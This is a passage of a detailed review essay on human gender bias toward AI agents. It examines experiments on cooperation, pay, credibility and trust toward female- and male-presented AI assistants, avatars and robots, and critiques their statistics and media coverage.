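A player gets T for defecting while the other cooperates, R if both cooperate, P if both defect, and S for cooperating while the other defects. T is higher than R and P is higher than S, so each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, each gets P, which is less than the R they would have got by cooperating. Cooperating therefore means giving up some possible gain and trusting the other player to do the same.

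Participants saw an icon and a line of text that described their partner as a human or an AI bot, and as female, male, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. They then chose to "go team" (cooperate) or "go solo" (defect) and predicted what the partner would do. The researchers used the predictions to distinguish two reasons for defecting. A participant who defects while expecting the partner to cooperate is exploiting it, but one who expects the partner to defect may only be protecting themselves, which the researchers treat as distrust.

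Overall, participants cooperated with humans 52% of the time and with AI 49% of the time, which is not a significant difference. When they defected, they did so to exploit their partner more often if it was an AI (40.6% of defections) than if it was a human (29.5%).

The partner's gender made a larger difference. With human and AI partners combined, exploitation accounted for 48.6% of defections against female partners and 18.4% of those against male partners, and distrust accounted for the rest. The share of exploitation was highest for the female AI among the eight kinds of partner. LMU Munich, where Karpus works, stresses in its press release *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025) that people exploited female-labelled AI even more than female-labelled humans.

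This is the experiment's best evidence of worse treatment, but the percentages are shares of defections, and people defected much less often against female partners. Multiplying the percentages by the published defection rates gives shares of all choices. The last column shows how often people exploited a partner they expected to cooperate.

| Partner's label (human and AI combined) | Cooperated | Exploited | Defected from distrust | Expected partner to cooperate | Exploited, if they expected cooperation |
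|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 59% | 20% | 21% | 73% | 28% |
| Male | 40% | 11% | 49% | 40% | 28% |
| Non-binary | 50% | 22% | 28% | 66% | 34% |
| No gender | 49% | 19% | 33% | 61% | 31% |

When people expected a partner to cooperate, they exploited female and male partners equally often. Female partners were exploited more overall because people trusted them more and so had more opportunities to exploit them. In absolute terms, non-binary partners were exploited slightly more than female ones.

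In a Prisoner's Dilemma, participants cooperated with the female AI 55.0% of the time and with the male AI 40.3%. Women cooperated with the female AI 61% of the time and with the male AI 44%, and men 48% and 36%. A player always earns more when the other one cooperates, whatever the player does, so the AI would have earned more with a female label. A defender of the view can reply that people's trust in female AI is itself part of the stereotype, and that an agent people assume to be nice will be exploited more often. Participants did exploit female partners more often, 20% of the time against 11% for male partners, but that disadvantage has to be weighed against the higher rate of cooperation.

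Participants cooperated with female humans 62.2% of the time, about seven percentage points more than with the female AI. They cooperated with male humans 39.1% of the time, and no less with the male AI. If "treated worse" means worse than a woman, this weakly supports the view, but when Bazazi and colleagues compared cooperation with humans and AI across the genders, the difference was not significant (p = .11).

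Their other tests are also weaker evidence about female AI than the headline suggests. They compared the observed behaviour with a simulation in which players' choices were unrelated to their predictions, and found a significant difference for every kind of partner. This shows that people's choices depended on what they expected, but not that they exploited female AI more than other partners. A test that did compare the genders found that male partners differed from the other three groups, but did not find this for female partners.

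The male label is therefore the exception here, as it was for the women in Cui and Yasseri's manager game. There it protected an AI that had given people bad news, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it made people expect selfishness. Perhaps people will accept a hard decision from a male-labelled AI that judges them but don't expect one to cooperate as a partner. Neither experiment gives much reason to think that people treat a female-labelled AI worse than one with no gender.

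The Prisoner's Dilemma also involves trust, because predicting that a partner will cooperate when it could gain by defecting means trusting its intentions. By that measure, people trusted female partners more than male ones (73% against 40%). The game does not measure competence, because neither choice takes skill.

### Less money for the same work

A team at the University of Limerick in Ireland published the office experiment in October 2026 in *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*. According to *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026), 189 people wearing virtual-reality headsets did office tasks with AI assistants. Each assistant was an ordinary text chatbot, a desktop robot with no face or movement, or a human avatar that sat beside the participant. The avatar was either a man called Johan or a woman called Johanna. All versions ran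 on the same language model.

The gender cue in this case was a whole humanlike character. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI* describes a Johan and Johanna from an earlier study as having distinctive faces and human bodies and clothes. If the later pair were similar, any difference in how people responded to them could come from the face, body, clothes or name.

Loupia (2026), in *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d’argent en moins*, reports that 93 of the 189 participants worked with Johan and 96 with Johanna, so everyone apparently met one of the two avatars and could compare it with the less human forms. At the end, participants divided real money between themselves and the assistant.

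Participants trusted the human-looking avatars more than the chatbot and the robot, gave them more credit for the work and shared more money with them. Tilo (2026), in *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds*, notes that the avatars Johan and Johanna both received significantly more than the robot.

Both female and male participants gave Johanna significantly less than Johan. Participants also saw Johanna as less human-like. The paper, as Tilo quotes it, found "no significant differences in trust and credit" between the two. Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) reported that people also tend to trust male-presenting agents more, which that result does not support.

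Most reports put the pay gap between Johan and Johanna at 10.25%. This is almost certainly a percentage of the total participants had to divide, although readers will naturally take it as a percentage of Johan's pay. According to Loupia, participants had 4 Swiss francs to divide and gave Johanna 42 centimes less on average, which is 10.5% of the total and close to the published figure. If 42 centimes were 10.25% of Johan's pay, he would have received 4.10 francs, more than there was to share. As a percentage of his pay, the gap was therefore larger than the headlines suggest. If Johan received half the total, for example, Johanna received 1.58 francs to his 2, or 21% less.

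The equal trust scores also call for caution, because a study with about 95 people per group could easily miss a modest advantage for either avatar.

Still, the strongest argument for this view is the difference between how participants rated the assistants and how they divided money with them. In interviews, participants said they had no preference between male and female attributes in an AI and spoke in favour of fairness. They then kept more of the money for themselves when the assistant looked like a woman. If people can rate two agents about equally and still reward them unequally, an experiment that only collects ratings may miss the bias. Mary Hausfeld, one of the paper's authors, says the design of AI systems "can activate those same assumptions and biases" people have about one another.

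Another explanation is that Johanna received less than Johan because she seemed less human. An AI has no use for money, so anyone who wanted to earn as much as possible would have kept all 4 francs. People who shared were presumably following a norm about how to treat a co-worker, and that norm should feel stronger the more human the co-worker seems. This would also explain why the avatars received more than the robot.

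Johanna may have seemed less human because she looked female, in which case the pay gap is still a gender bias that works through human-likeness. But Bazazi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people saw female bots as more human-like than male ones, the reverse of the Limerick result. That makes it more likely that people reacted badly to something about this particular avatar, such as stiffer movement or a less convincing face. Because the experiment used only one avatar of each gender, separating the effect of gender from the effect of Johanna's design would require testing several of each.

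The experiment also had no human avatar without a clear gender. The chatbot and the robot can't serve as a gender-neutral comparison, because they differ from Johanna in far more than gender, and she did better than the robot anyway. An avatar of ambiguous gender, as human-like as the other two, would show whether people held money back from Johanna or were unusually generous to Johan.

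## The view that the fit between gender and task decides

According to the task-fit view, people rate an agent higher when its apparent gender matches the stereotype of its task and lower when the two clash, so they should prefer a feminine agent for advice on childcare and a masculine one for advice on car repairs. Neither gender would have a general advantage, and a feminine agent might do well in one experiment and badly in another because it had a different job. Grassini (2026) treats this as an established finding about robots, giving healthcare and security work as examples. Parlangeli, Palmitesta and colleagues (2022) were more cautious, writing in *Gender role stereotypes at work in humanoid robots* that research on the question had not yet produced conclusive knowledge.

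### Only feminine assistants depended on the task

The best recent evidence comes from *Gender and task alignment influences the credibility of feminine but not masculine...* (Videira and DeAndrea, 2026, *Human-Machine Communication*). Participants rated the credibility of AI assistants that appeared female or male and performed either a stereotypically feminine or a stereotypically masculine task. Credibility covers competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. Goodwill, the impression that the assistant has the user's interests at heart, is close to warmth.

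Female assistants had no overall advantage. People found assistants they saw as very feminine most credible at feminine tasks and least credible at masculine ones. The credibility of assistants they saw as masculine did not depend on the task.

This is only half of what the task-fit view predicts, because masculine assistants should also have received higher ratings on masculine tasks and lower ones on feminine tasks. The invented scores below, on a scale from 1 to 7, show the difference.

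| Pattern | Agent | Feminine task | Masculine task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided fit | Feminine | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Two-sided fit | Masculine | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| One-sided fit | Feminine | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| One-sided fit | Masculine | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

In both patterns, the average difference between feminine and masculine agents is zero. A study that mixed the two kinds of task would find no main effect of gender, and a study that used only one kind would find an advantage or a penalty for feminine agents. The interaction is the effect of the task on feminine agents minus its effect on masculine ones:

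interaction = (F on feminine task − F on masculine task) − (M on feminine task − M on masculine task)

The interaction is 2 points with two-sided fit and 1 point with one-sided fit. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of participants needed to detect it, so small studies could easily miss a one-sided pattern. Even when the interaction is significant, researchers have to look at feminine and masculine agents separately, as Videira and DeAndrea did, to tell which pattern is present.

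Masculine assistants were rated about the same across tasks, which helps to rule out the simpler explanation that the masculine tasks were harder for an AI or less suited to one. If they had been, masculine assistants should have lost credibility on them too.

The lack-of-fit model can explain why feminine assistants did badly on masculine tasks. It explains the results for masculine assistants less well, since by the same logic they should do badly on feminine tasks. However, Manzi's review had already found mixed evidence that human men face such a penalty.

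The asymmetry may arise because people already tend to assume an AI is male. Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (2025) notes that people typically perceive ChatGPT as male by default. A masculine appearance would then add little, while a feminine one would stand out and bring to mind beliefs about what women are good at. Or the masculine assistants may have looked less strongly gendered than the very feminine ones, which would make them a weaker test. Han and colleagues had this problem with one of their "male" faces.

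The finding also depends on perceived gender, and a task can change how feminine an agent seems. According to Trinity College Dublin, people stop seeing ChatGPT as male when a description emphasises "feminine" abilities such as emotional support. People might therefore rate an assistant as more feminine if they think it is good at a feminine task or bad at a masculine one. That would produce part of the pattern even if the assistant's appearance had no effect on credibility. Comparing assistants by the gender the researchers gave them avoids this problem, because participants' opinions can't influence which version they see.

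### Earlier work on robots and teaching agents

Eyssel and Hegel's study of short-haired and long-haired robots is an early test of task fit that used faces. According to Pacific Standard's *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot*, 60 students looked at pictures of robot heads that differed only in hair length and the curve of the lips, then rated how likely they would be to use each robot for various jobs. They thought the short-haired robot more suitable for repairing devices and guarding a house, and the long-haired one more suitable for household chores and looking after children and elderly people.

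Fit mattered in both directions in that study, unlike in Videira and DeAndrea's experiment. But the students were matching a picture to a list of chores, and they didn't see a robot do any of them. With so little information, people will probably fall back on stereotypes. Preferring one robot for childcare also doesn't mean that people would distrust the other if they saw it do the job.

Later researchers gave their robots tasks. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2023) reviewed 35 papers with 3,902 participants in total. In one experiment, people sorted objects into a sewing box or a toolbox while a robot with a male or female name and voice gave instructions. This design is good because the two tasks differ in little except the gender stereotype. Other researchers compared ordering a taxi with caring for a baby, or healthcare with security, but those pairs differ in many other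 ways, including how much warmth the job requires.

Perugia and Lisy conclude that a robot's gender mainly affects stereotyping and has no effect on whether people like or accept the robot. This narrows the 2012 finding, because people may see a long-haired robot as a carer without liking it any less in another role. The review is also only indirect evidence about faces, since researchers changed the robot's voice, often along with its name, in 78% of the studies and its facial features in only 17%.

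Neuteboom and de Graaf's *Cobbler Stick With Your Reads* (2021) did not find that robots seemed more competent when their gender fit the task. In the experiment, 89 people evaluated a male or female robot with either an analytical or a social task. They rated robots as more competent, and trusted their abilities more, when the task was analytical, whatever the robot's gender. They may have thought that machines are better at analysis than at dealing with people. With about 22 people per group, though, the experiment could have missed a sizeable interaction between gender and task.

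Research on virtual characters is just as mixed. *The Impact of Pedagogical Agents' Gender on Academic Learning* (Armando, Ochs and Régner, 2022) reviewed 59 articles, mostly about characters that teach, advise or question people on screen. The table gives some of the results most relevant to task fit. The last column is based on common stereotypes about each job, which participants may not have shared.

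| The agent's job | Participants | Result | Does it support task fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving advice in a quiz | 116 | Male agent more persuasive on sport, female agent on fashion | Yes |
| Questioning people at a simulated airport screening | 88 | Male agent rated more trustworthy and expert, female agent more likable | Yes |
| Answering medical questions | 8 | People more comfortable and confident with the female agent | Yes, if health advice seems feminine |
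| Teaching engineering (judged from pictures) | 77 schoolchildren | Young female agent most popular, old female agent least | No |
| Negotiating its own salary | 93 | Assertive female agent more persuasive than assertive male agent | No |
| Interviewing people for a job in finance | 316 | People trusted an agent of their own gender more | No |

The quiz is the clearest example because the same two characters answered both kinds of question. Participants rated the female character as more competent in general but found the male one more persuasive about sport. This suggests that a stereotype about the topic can affect how persuasive a character is, even when people's general impression favors the other character.

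The engineering result suggests that other features can outweigh the stereotype. The children, who were about 13 on average, ranked the young woman first and the older woman last, with both men in between. Age mattered so much that knowing an agent was female did not help predict its rank. In the finance interviews, trust depended on whether the agent's gender matched the participant's. Women trusted a female interviewer more and men trusted a male one, although the job was the same for everyone.

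Designers who always match an agent's face to the stereotype for its task may also lose benefits that ratings of the agent do not measure. In another experiment in the review, 111 women listened to a virtual character describe female engineers and the benefits of engineering. Those who heard it from a female character held fewer stereotypes about engineering afterwards.

If task fit affects behaviour, people should follow a female AI's advice less on masculine tasks. *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, reports two experiments on how much influence people accept from a partner when making decisions. In the first, the partner was a human or an AI, presented as male or female. Participants accepted less influence from women than from men, but as much from a female AI as from a male one. The second experiment used two types of task and found no disadvantage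 for the female AI on either.

This null result is somewhat informative because the first experiment detected the bias against human women, so a bias of similar size against female AI should have shown up too. The finding doesn't contradict Videira and DeAndrea's, since a person can think an assistant less credible and still take its advice. It suggests that an agent can lose credibility without becoming less influential.

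### A female "super-expert" in a technical field

*When Gender Meets Super-Expertise* (Mazzù, Ricciardi and De Angelis, 2026) found signs that a woman might do better in a masculine field if she had outstanding credentials, but the gendered adviser was a human and the AI had no gender. The researchers showed 169 people in Europe an AI-assisted recommendation for a virtual-reality headset, accompanied by a male or female expert. They described the expert either as an industry expert or as a "super-expert" with impressive credentials and more than 30 years of experience.

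Participants rated how transparent the recommendation was, meaning how clear, open and detailed its product information seemed. When the adviser was a super-expert, they rated the woman's recommendation 0.56 points higher than the man's on a seven-point scale (p = .056). When the adviser was an ordinary expert, they rated the man's 0.21 points higher (p = .49). Neither difference reached the usual threshold for significance, nor did the interaction between gender and expertise (p = .067). Mazzù and colleagues suggest that a woman with great authority in a male field defies expectations, which makes people pay closer attention to what she says.

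If that is right, a mismatch between gender and task can help someone whose ability is not in doubt. But transparency is not the same as competence or trustworthiness, and people may treat a woman with a 30-year career very differently from a machine with a woman's face, because the woman had to earn her position.

The researchers also conclude that greater transparency made people less willing to buy the headset, but their published figures seem to imply the opposite. They coded buying as 1, seeking more information as 2 and keeping the money as 3. The average they report, 2.01, matches this order (the reverse order would give 1.99). The correlation of −.38 between transparency and this score would therefore mean that people who found the recommendation more transparent were closer to buying.

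### Is managing a masculine task?

The task-fit view predicts how people will rate AI managers only if we know whether they see the job as masculine or feminine. Han and colleagues treated leadership as masculine because of research on human leaders. They cite meta-analytic evidence that men and women lead equally well overall, but that people evaluate men more favourably in male-dominated settings and women more favourably in fields such as education and social services. If picking the best player in a puzzle game is a masculine task, their face experiment contradicts the view, because managers with feminine faces received the highest competence ratings when the view predicts the lowest.

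But Cui and Yasseri's participants may not have seen the job as masculine. They had no strong preference for male over female managers before they played, and choosing a winner from a team's work is similar to what a teacher does when marking a group project.

If people thought of the job as feminine, the task-fit view predicts the advantage for feminine faces. But the job consists of judging people even-handedly, and the raters of the faces had grouped fairness with warmth, so participants should then also have rated feminine managers as fairer. The face experiment found no significant overall difference in fairness or leadership.

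A task that people see as masculine can also call for a trait they associate with women. Han and colleagues mention research on driving in which the usual gender effect reversed because people valued caution. The traits people want in an agent for a particular job may therefore matter more than whether they see the job as male or female. For example, someone who has just done a puzzle for a small bonus might prefer a careful judge to an assertive one.

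Mazzù and colleagues asked participants six questions about whether the product category suited a particular gender and six about whether the recommender suited the product. But the published results cover only transparency and the choice to buy, so they don't show whether participants thought of the headset as masculine. In the manager game, all six rating scales are about the manager rather than the job. Asking participants whether choosing a winner seemed like a man's or a woman's work would show which prediction the task-fit view makes there.

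Even then, task fit could not explain why the manager experiments disagree, because the job was the same in all of them. It can account for the lack of a gender effect in Han and colleagues' text experiment if a pronoun is too weak a cue. Videira and DeAndrea's results support this, because the assistants with the highest and lowest credibility were both among those that people saw as very feminine. But task fit cannot explain why a female label lowered ratings in Cui and Yasseri's experiment while a feminine face raised them in Han and colleagues'.

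## The view that a gendered face alone changes little

That conflict matters less if the gender of an AI's face usually has little effect. In several experiments, people gave masculine and feminine AI faces about the same ratings. The ratings depended more on who was giving them, or on whether the face seemed to smile or scowl. In Han and colleagues' face experiment, winning or losing the bonus mattered far more than the face's perceived gender. On this view, any advantage or penalty for feminine faces is too small to appear reliably.

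### Nine faces and 359 raters

The most direct test of this view is *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026). Its participants were 120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people, who believed they were giving feedback on a prototype virtual assistant. They saw three masculine, three feminine and three neutral computer-generated faces, one at a time and in random order. In an earlier study, 30 people had rated how masculine, feminine and neutral these faces looked. The pictures stopped at the forehead, so they showed no hair.

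Participants rated each face on five measures. Agency covered whether the avatar could lead, make important decisions and stand its ground, and communion covered whether it could show affection, empathy and kindness. The other measures were likeability, attractiveness and willingness to interact with the avatar.

Agency is close to competence and communion is close to warmth, but neither is a rating of trust. An assistant can seem assertive without seeming competent, or kind without seeming honest. One of the three questions used for the willingness score was about trust, but Reina and colleagues published only the average of the three.

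They expected people to see feminine faces as lower in agency, higher in communion and more likeable than masculine ones, and to apply neither stereotype to neutral faces. The results supported none of these predictions. The table compares the effect of the face's gender with the effect of the participant's gender, then gives each group's average rating across all nine faces.

| Measure (scale) | Face's gender, F | Participant's gender, F | Men | Women | Non-binary people |
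|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (1–7) | 1.00 | 42.99 | 4.52 | 4.41 | 3.26 |
| Communion (1–7) | 1.49 | 33.47 | 4.36 | 4.16 | 3.15 |
| Willingness to interact (1–7) | 1.25 | 58.00 | 4.52 | 4.20 | 2.77 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 1.16 | 27.96 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Attractiveness (0–100) | 2.40 | 40.00 | 52.76 | 49.69 | 28.09 |

The face's gender had no significant effect on any of the five measures. Non-binary participants gave lower ratings than men and women on all five, while men and women did not differ significantly. No group favoured faces of its own gender, and non-binary participants rated the neutral faces no more highly than the others.

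### Why so many raters could still miss an effect

A sample of 359 people looks large enough to rule out all but a tiny effect. But the researchers wanted to know about masculine and feminine faces in general, so their analysis treated the faces as a sample too, and there were only nine of them. Their published figures show how much this matters. When a test compares three categories, the p value follows from F:

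p = (1 + 2F/d)^(−d/2)

Here d is the error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations left for estimating chance variation. For agency, F was 1.00 and p was .421, which fits a d of 6 (nine faces minus three categories). F must reach 5.14 to be significant when d is 6, but only about 3.0 when d is in the hundreds.

More raters would therefore have helped very little. Judging by the published standard errors, Reina and colleagues could have reliably detected a difference between masculine and feminine faces only if it was very roughly a point or more on the seven-point scales for communion and willingness to interact. The effect that Han and colleagues found for trust would amount to about a quarter of a point on such a scale. Reina and colleagues' results can rule out a large general effect of a face's gender, but not one that small.

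The same reasoning weakens the opposing evidence, because Han and colleagues' analysis counted people, not pictures, and they used only six composites.

Another possible reason for the null result is that the gender cues were too weak. Reina and colleagues suggest that without hair, make-up or clothes, participants may have seen all the avatars as male by default. They did not ask these participants how feminine each face looked, so they could not check this. If they are right, the experiment shows little about faces that viewers clearly see as female.

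### Attitudes toward women and men

After rating the faces, participants filled in questionnaires on hostile and benevolent attitudes toward women and men. Benevolent attitudes can also be prejudiced. Those toward men, for instance, include the beliefs that men are competent and that women have a duty to look after them.

Non-binary participants scored far lower on most of these scales. They averaged 1.12 for hostile sexism, compared with 2.82 for men and 2.76 for women, and 0.67 for hostility toward men, compared with 2.84 for men and 2.44 for women. When Reina and colleagues controlled for these scores, the groups no longer differed significantly on agency, communion or likeability. Participant gender still had a significant effect on willingness to interact, but its F value fell from 58.00 to 4.69.

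The researchers suggest that non-binary participants rejected gender stereotypes and may have disliked a set of faces that ran from masculine to feminine with "neutral" in the middle. They add that many non-binary people may identify more with a mixture of masculine and feminine features than with an absence of both.

People who were more hostile toward men generally gave the avatars higher ratings, whatever the face's gender, which makes little sense as a prejudice. Part of the result may have a different explanation. As the researchers acknowledge, some people may agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them. They would score higher on the sexism scales and also rate every face higher. Controlling for the attitude scores could then remove the difference between groups without explaining it.

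A general habit of agreeing can't fully explain these results, because it would have pushed the ratings of men and non-binary participants in the same direction. Instead, benevolence toward men went with higher ratings among men and lower ratings among non-binary participants.

The evidence that prejudice changed how people responded to a face's gender was slight. Women who scored higher on hostile sexism rated feminine faces higher on agency and communion, but not masculine or neutral ones. The interaction barely reached significance (p = .048), and hostility toward women would more naturally predict lower ratings.

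The face could still matter despite the large differences between groups of raters, because someone who gives every face a low score can still prefer one to another. When an experiment assigns each person one face at random, harsh and generous raters are spread about evenly across the faces, so their differences add noise but do not cancel a real effect.

AI job interviewers showed a similar pattern. *Hi. I’m Molly, Your Virtual Interviewer!* (Biswas, Jung and colleagues, 2024) tested six versions of a video interview with 218 people, varying the virtual interviewer's gender and skin colour. The interviewer's characteristics had no significant effect on people's overall experience, but the interviewees' own characteristics affected how they saw the process. Each version had only about 36 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the interviewer's appearance.

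### An interviewer that turned everyone down

The best evidence that a gendered face alone has little effect on trust comes from *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026). The study's avatars had hair, professional clothes and photorealistic moving faces, and about 95% of participants identified the avatar's gender as intended, so weak gender cues can't explain a null result.

The final analysis covered 215 people in the UK, Germany and the US, all of whom identified as women or men and as black or white. They applied for an imaginary customer-support job and answered four questions aloud in a video call. The interviewer appeared as a black man, a black woman, a white man or a white woman, all with the same voice settings. It used a language model to respond to answers and ask short follow-up questions.

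After about three minutes, participants rated the interviewer on 27 pairs of words. Eighteen formed a scale of "cognitive trust", which included untrustworthy–trustworthy and incompetent–competent. The other nine, such as impersonal–personal and rude–friendly, measured "affective trust". Every participant then watched a video in which the same avatar told them they had not got the job, whatever they had said.

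The avatar's gender made almost no difference to trust. On the seven-point scale for cognitive trust, male and female avatars both averaged about 5.5, differing by 0.02 points (p = .82). Affective trust did not differ significantly either. It also did not matter whether the avatar's gender matched the participant's.

With groups of about 105 and 110, the margin of error on that gap is about ±0.3 points, or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The study therefore makes a large effect of gender unlikely, but it does not rule out an effect as small as Han and colleagues'.

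The avatar's race did affect cognitive trust, which averaged 5.64 for black avatars and 5.28 for white ones (p = .020). Lau and colleagues used only one avatar for each combination of race and gender, so this difference may reflect how friendly or attractive a particular face looked. For the same reason, an unusually likeable male avatar could have hidden an advantage for female ones.

### Conflicting reports about resemblance

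News reports disagree about how participants reacted to an avatar that resembled them. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why even unbiased AI can seem unfair in job interviews*, wrote that people most similar to their avatar were more likely to feel unfairly treated. TechNews' headline, *當 AI 面試官「膚色不同」，落選求職者更容易質疑被偏見刷掉* (2026), is nearly the opposite: rejected applicants were quicker to suspect bias when the interviewer's skin colour differed from theirs.

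The confusion arises because Lau and colleagues measured two things after the rejection. One was whether participants thought their ethnicity had influenced how the interviewer treated them. On a five-point scale, this suspicion averaged 2.19 when the avatar's race differed from theirs and 1.82 when it matched (p = .027). The TechNews headline is accurate on this point, although both averages are on the "disagree" side of the scale. Matching the avatar's gender to the participant's made no significant difference to this suspicion.

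The other measure was how fair participants thought the outcome was, again on a five-point scale:

| What the participant and avatar shared | Average fairness of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither race nor gender | 2.90 |
| Gender only | 2.64 |
| Race only | 2.62 |
| Both race and gender | 2.92 |

People who shared exactly one characteristic with the avatar rated the outcome least fair, and those who shared both rated it most fair. Nordqvist's opening claim is therefore wrong, although a list later in the same article describes the pattern correctly. TUM's own press release, *How fair does AI seem in job interviews?*, reports both findings accurately.

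Lau and colleagues found that sharing the avatar's gender had no overall effect on fairness (p = .61). Gender played a part only in combination with race, in a pattern that depends on the race and gender of both the participant and the avatar. The gap is a little over a quarter of a point (p = .030), and the finding needs replication before anyone relies on it. The researchers had drawn on a theory that predicts favouritism toward avatars like oneself. They suggest that people scrutinise an avatar more closely when it partly resembles them.

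Eye tracking gave a similar result. Among the 152 participants with usable recordings, those facing an avatar of another race looked at its face in a more concentrated way, with longer fixations and shorter jumps between them. Facing an avatar of another gender had no such effect.

The researchers measured applicants' trust only before the rejection, so they can't say whether the rejection lowered it. Some coverage nevertheless implies that it destroyed their trust. *How Fair Does AI Seem in Job Interviews?* (2026), from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, says applicants mostly trusted the avatars "only until they receive a rejection". Because every applicant was rejected, the experiment also can't show how much the decision mattered compared with the face.

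It does offer one check on Cui and Yasseri's conclusion, from their manager game, that people especially resent bad news from a female AI. When the published figures are combined, about 51% of participants felt negative after a rejection from a male avatar and 45% after one from a female avatar. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no hint of a penalty for the female avatars.

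### Expression mattered when gender did not

An older robot experiment suggests that people may respond to aspects of a face other than its gender. In *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* (Ghazali, Ham and colleagues, 2018), a robot with an animated face projected onto a human-like head advised 72 people in a game where they chose ingredients for an alien's drink. For each of ten choices, players could spend one credit to decide for themselves or two to ask the robot. A correct choice earned four credits, but players did not learn which choices were correct until the end.

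The adviser had a male or female face and voice. Its face had either upturned eyebrows and lips or lowered eyebrows and a downturned mouth. These expressions were based on earlier research into which faces people trust.

The expression had a large effect on trust, which averaged 5.29 on a seven-point scale for the upturned face and 4.38 for the downturned one (partial eta squared = .19). Players also asked the upturned face for help more often, 5.3 times out of ten compared with 4.3, a marginally significant difference. But trust averaged about 4.83 whether or not the robot's gender matched the player's (p = .98), and the robot's own gender had no significant effect either.

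Male players trusted the robot more than female players did, with averages of 5.02 and 4.57. This fits the view that ratings depend more on the viewer than on whether the face is male or female.

The comparison between expression and gender is somewhat lopsided, because a scowl signals hostility and this robot was already giving orders such as "Definitely, choose honey!" Players found the downturned face less attractive and felt angrier with it, and liking for the robot statistically accounted for the full effect of expression on trust. With so few players, the experiment could also have missed a difference of nearly half a point between male and female robots. Players did report more negative thoughts about a robot of the opposite gender (p = .05), so gender was relevant to at least one reaction.

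The experiment is still useful because Ghazali and colleagues varied expression and gender separately. Reverse correlation does not separate them, so participants may have trusted Han and colleagues' feminine managers partly because those faces had more pleasant expressions. To test this, researchers would need masculine and feminine faces that raters had already judged equally warm.

### Whether a role or a decision brings out the effect

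It may seem unfair to set a null result from portraits with no job against a positive result from a manager that hands out money. People have little reason to think about competence when a face has nothing to do. The interviewer and the robot adviser answer part of this objection, because both had a role:

| Experiment | The agent's role | When people rated trust | Effect of the agent's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
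| Reina and colleagues | None, beyond being a prototype assistant | On seeing each face, as one of three questions | None detected |
| Ghazali and colleagues | Adviser in a game | After taking or ignoring its advice | None detected |
| Lau and colleagues | Job interviewer | After the interview, before its decision | None detected |
| Han and colleagues, with faces | Manager awarding a bonus | After its decision | Small advantage for feminine faces |

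A role alone therefore does not seem to produce a large gender effect. The manager experiment was the only one in which people rated trust after the agent had made a decision about them, and the advantage in trust was significant only among those who had won the bonus. Nobody in the other three experiments had received such good news from the agent before rating it. The null results could all be correct, and people could still trust an agent more with a feminine face when it rewards them.

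That reconciliation is tentative, because the difference between winners and losers in the manager experiment was not itself significant. Researchers could test it by adapting the interview study to use several avatars of each gender, offer the job to a random half of participants, and measure trust before and after the decision. If the avatar's gender still made no difference among those who got the job, the case for a general advantage of feminine faces would be much weaker.

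## Does the evidence show that faces differ from text?

Several other experiments with gendered faces found no effect on trust, so it matters how secure Han and colleagues' positive result is. Besides reporting an advantage for feminine faces, they conclude that showing a face caused the manager's gender to matter, because gender made no significant difference when people read about it and a small one when they saw it. But these results come from two separate experiments, which they analysed individually before comparing the conclusions. Since people were not randomly assigned to read a description or see a face, the design does not support their claim that it "isolates the causal role of textual versus anthropomorphic visual representation".

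Women made up 48% of the text sample and 53% of the face sample. Fewer than 2% of pairs of random samples from the same pool would differ by that much. The five-point difference is far too small to create the result by itself, but it suggests that the samples may have differed in other ways that nobody measured, such as how much experience people had with AI.

### The missing test

A significant result and a non-significant one can come from effects of similar size. Suppose people rate feminine managers 0.5 points above masculine ones when they see faces and 0.2 points above when they read text, and each gap has a standard error of 0.2. The first gap is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is significant, and the second is only one. But a claim that faces differ from text is a claim about the difference between the gaps:

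z = (gap with faces − gap with text) / √(SE(faces)² + SE(text)²) = 0.3 / 0.28 ≈ 1.1

It would have to reach 1.96 to be significant. Han and colleagues report no test of this kind.

Their tables do allow a rough comparison of effect sizes. Among people who won the bonus, where the gender of the face mattered most, gender had these effects (partial eta squared):

| Rating | Text | Faces |
|---|---|---|
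| Competence | .010 (p = .14) | .020 (p = .012) |
| Trustworthiness | .006 (p = .33) | .021 (p = .011) |
| Fairness | .012 (p = .11) | .014 (p = .051) |
| Leadership | .005 (p = .42) | .008 (p = .19) |
| Willingness to work with it | .006 (p = .30) | .008 (p = .19) |
| Teammate | .001 (p = .81) | .003 (p = .51) |

The effect on fairness was almost the same in both experiments. The effect on competence was twice as large with faces as with text, and the effect on trust was more than three times as large. However, these estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on competence runs from zero to about .035 with text, and from about .001 to .05 with faces.

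Two properties of partial eta squared also make such comparisons difficult. It can't be negative, so even with no real effect it averages about .005 in groups of this size, and most of the text figures are close to that. It also doesn't show the direction of an effect. The .010 for competence in text could mean that winners favoured "she", "he" or the manager with no pronoun. If they favoured "he", the two experiments differ by more than the table suggests.

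The full samples give Han and colleagues better support. They report that every p value for gender in the text experiment was above .10. For a test of three groups, p fixes the effect size:

partial η² = 1 − p^(2/d)

With text, gender's effect on every rating had a p value above .10, which, with 1,143 error degrees of freedom, means an effect size below about .004. With faces, the effect size was .006 for trust and .009 for competence. The best estimate for competence is therefore more than twice as high with faces, but without a direct test, nobody can say whether the gap is due to chance.

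### What the text experiment could have missed

The chance of detecting an effect depends on the number of participants, N, and the effect's size, f, through a quantity called the noncentrality parameter:

λ = N × f²

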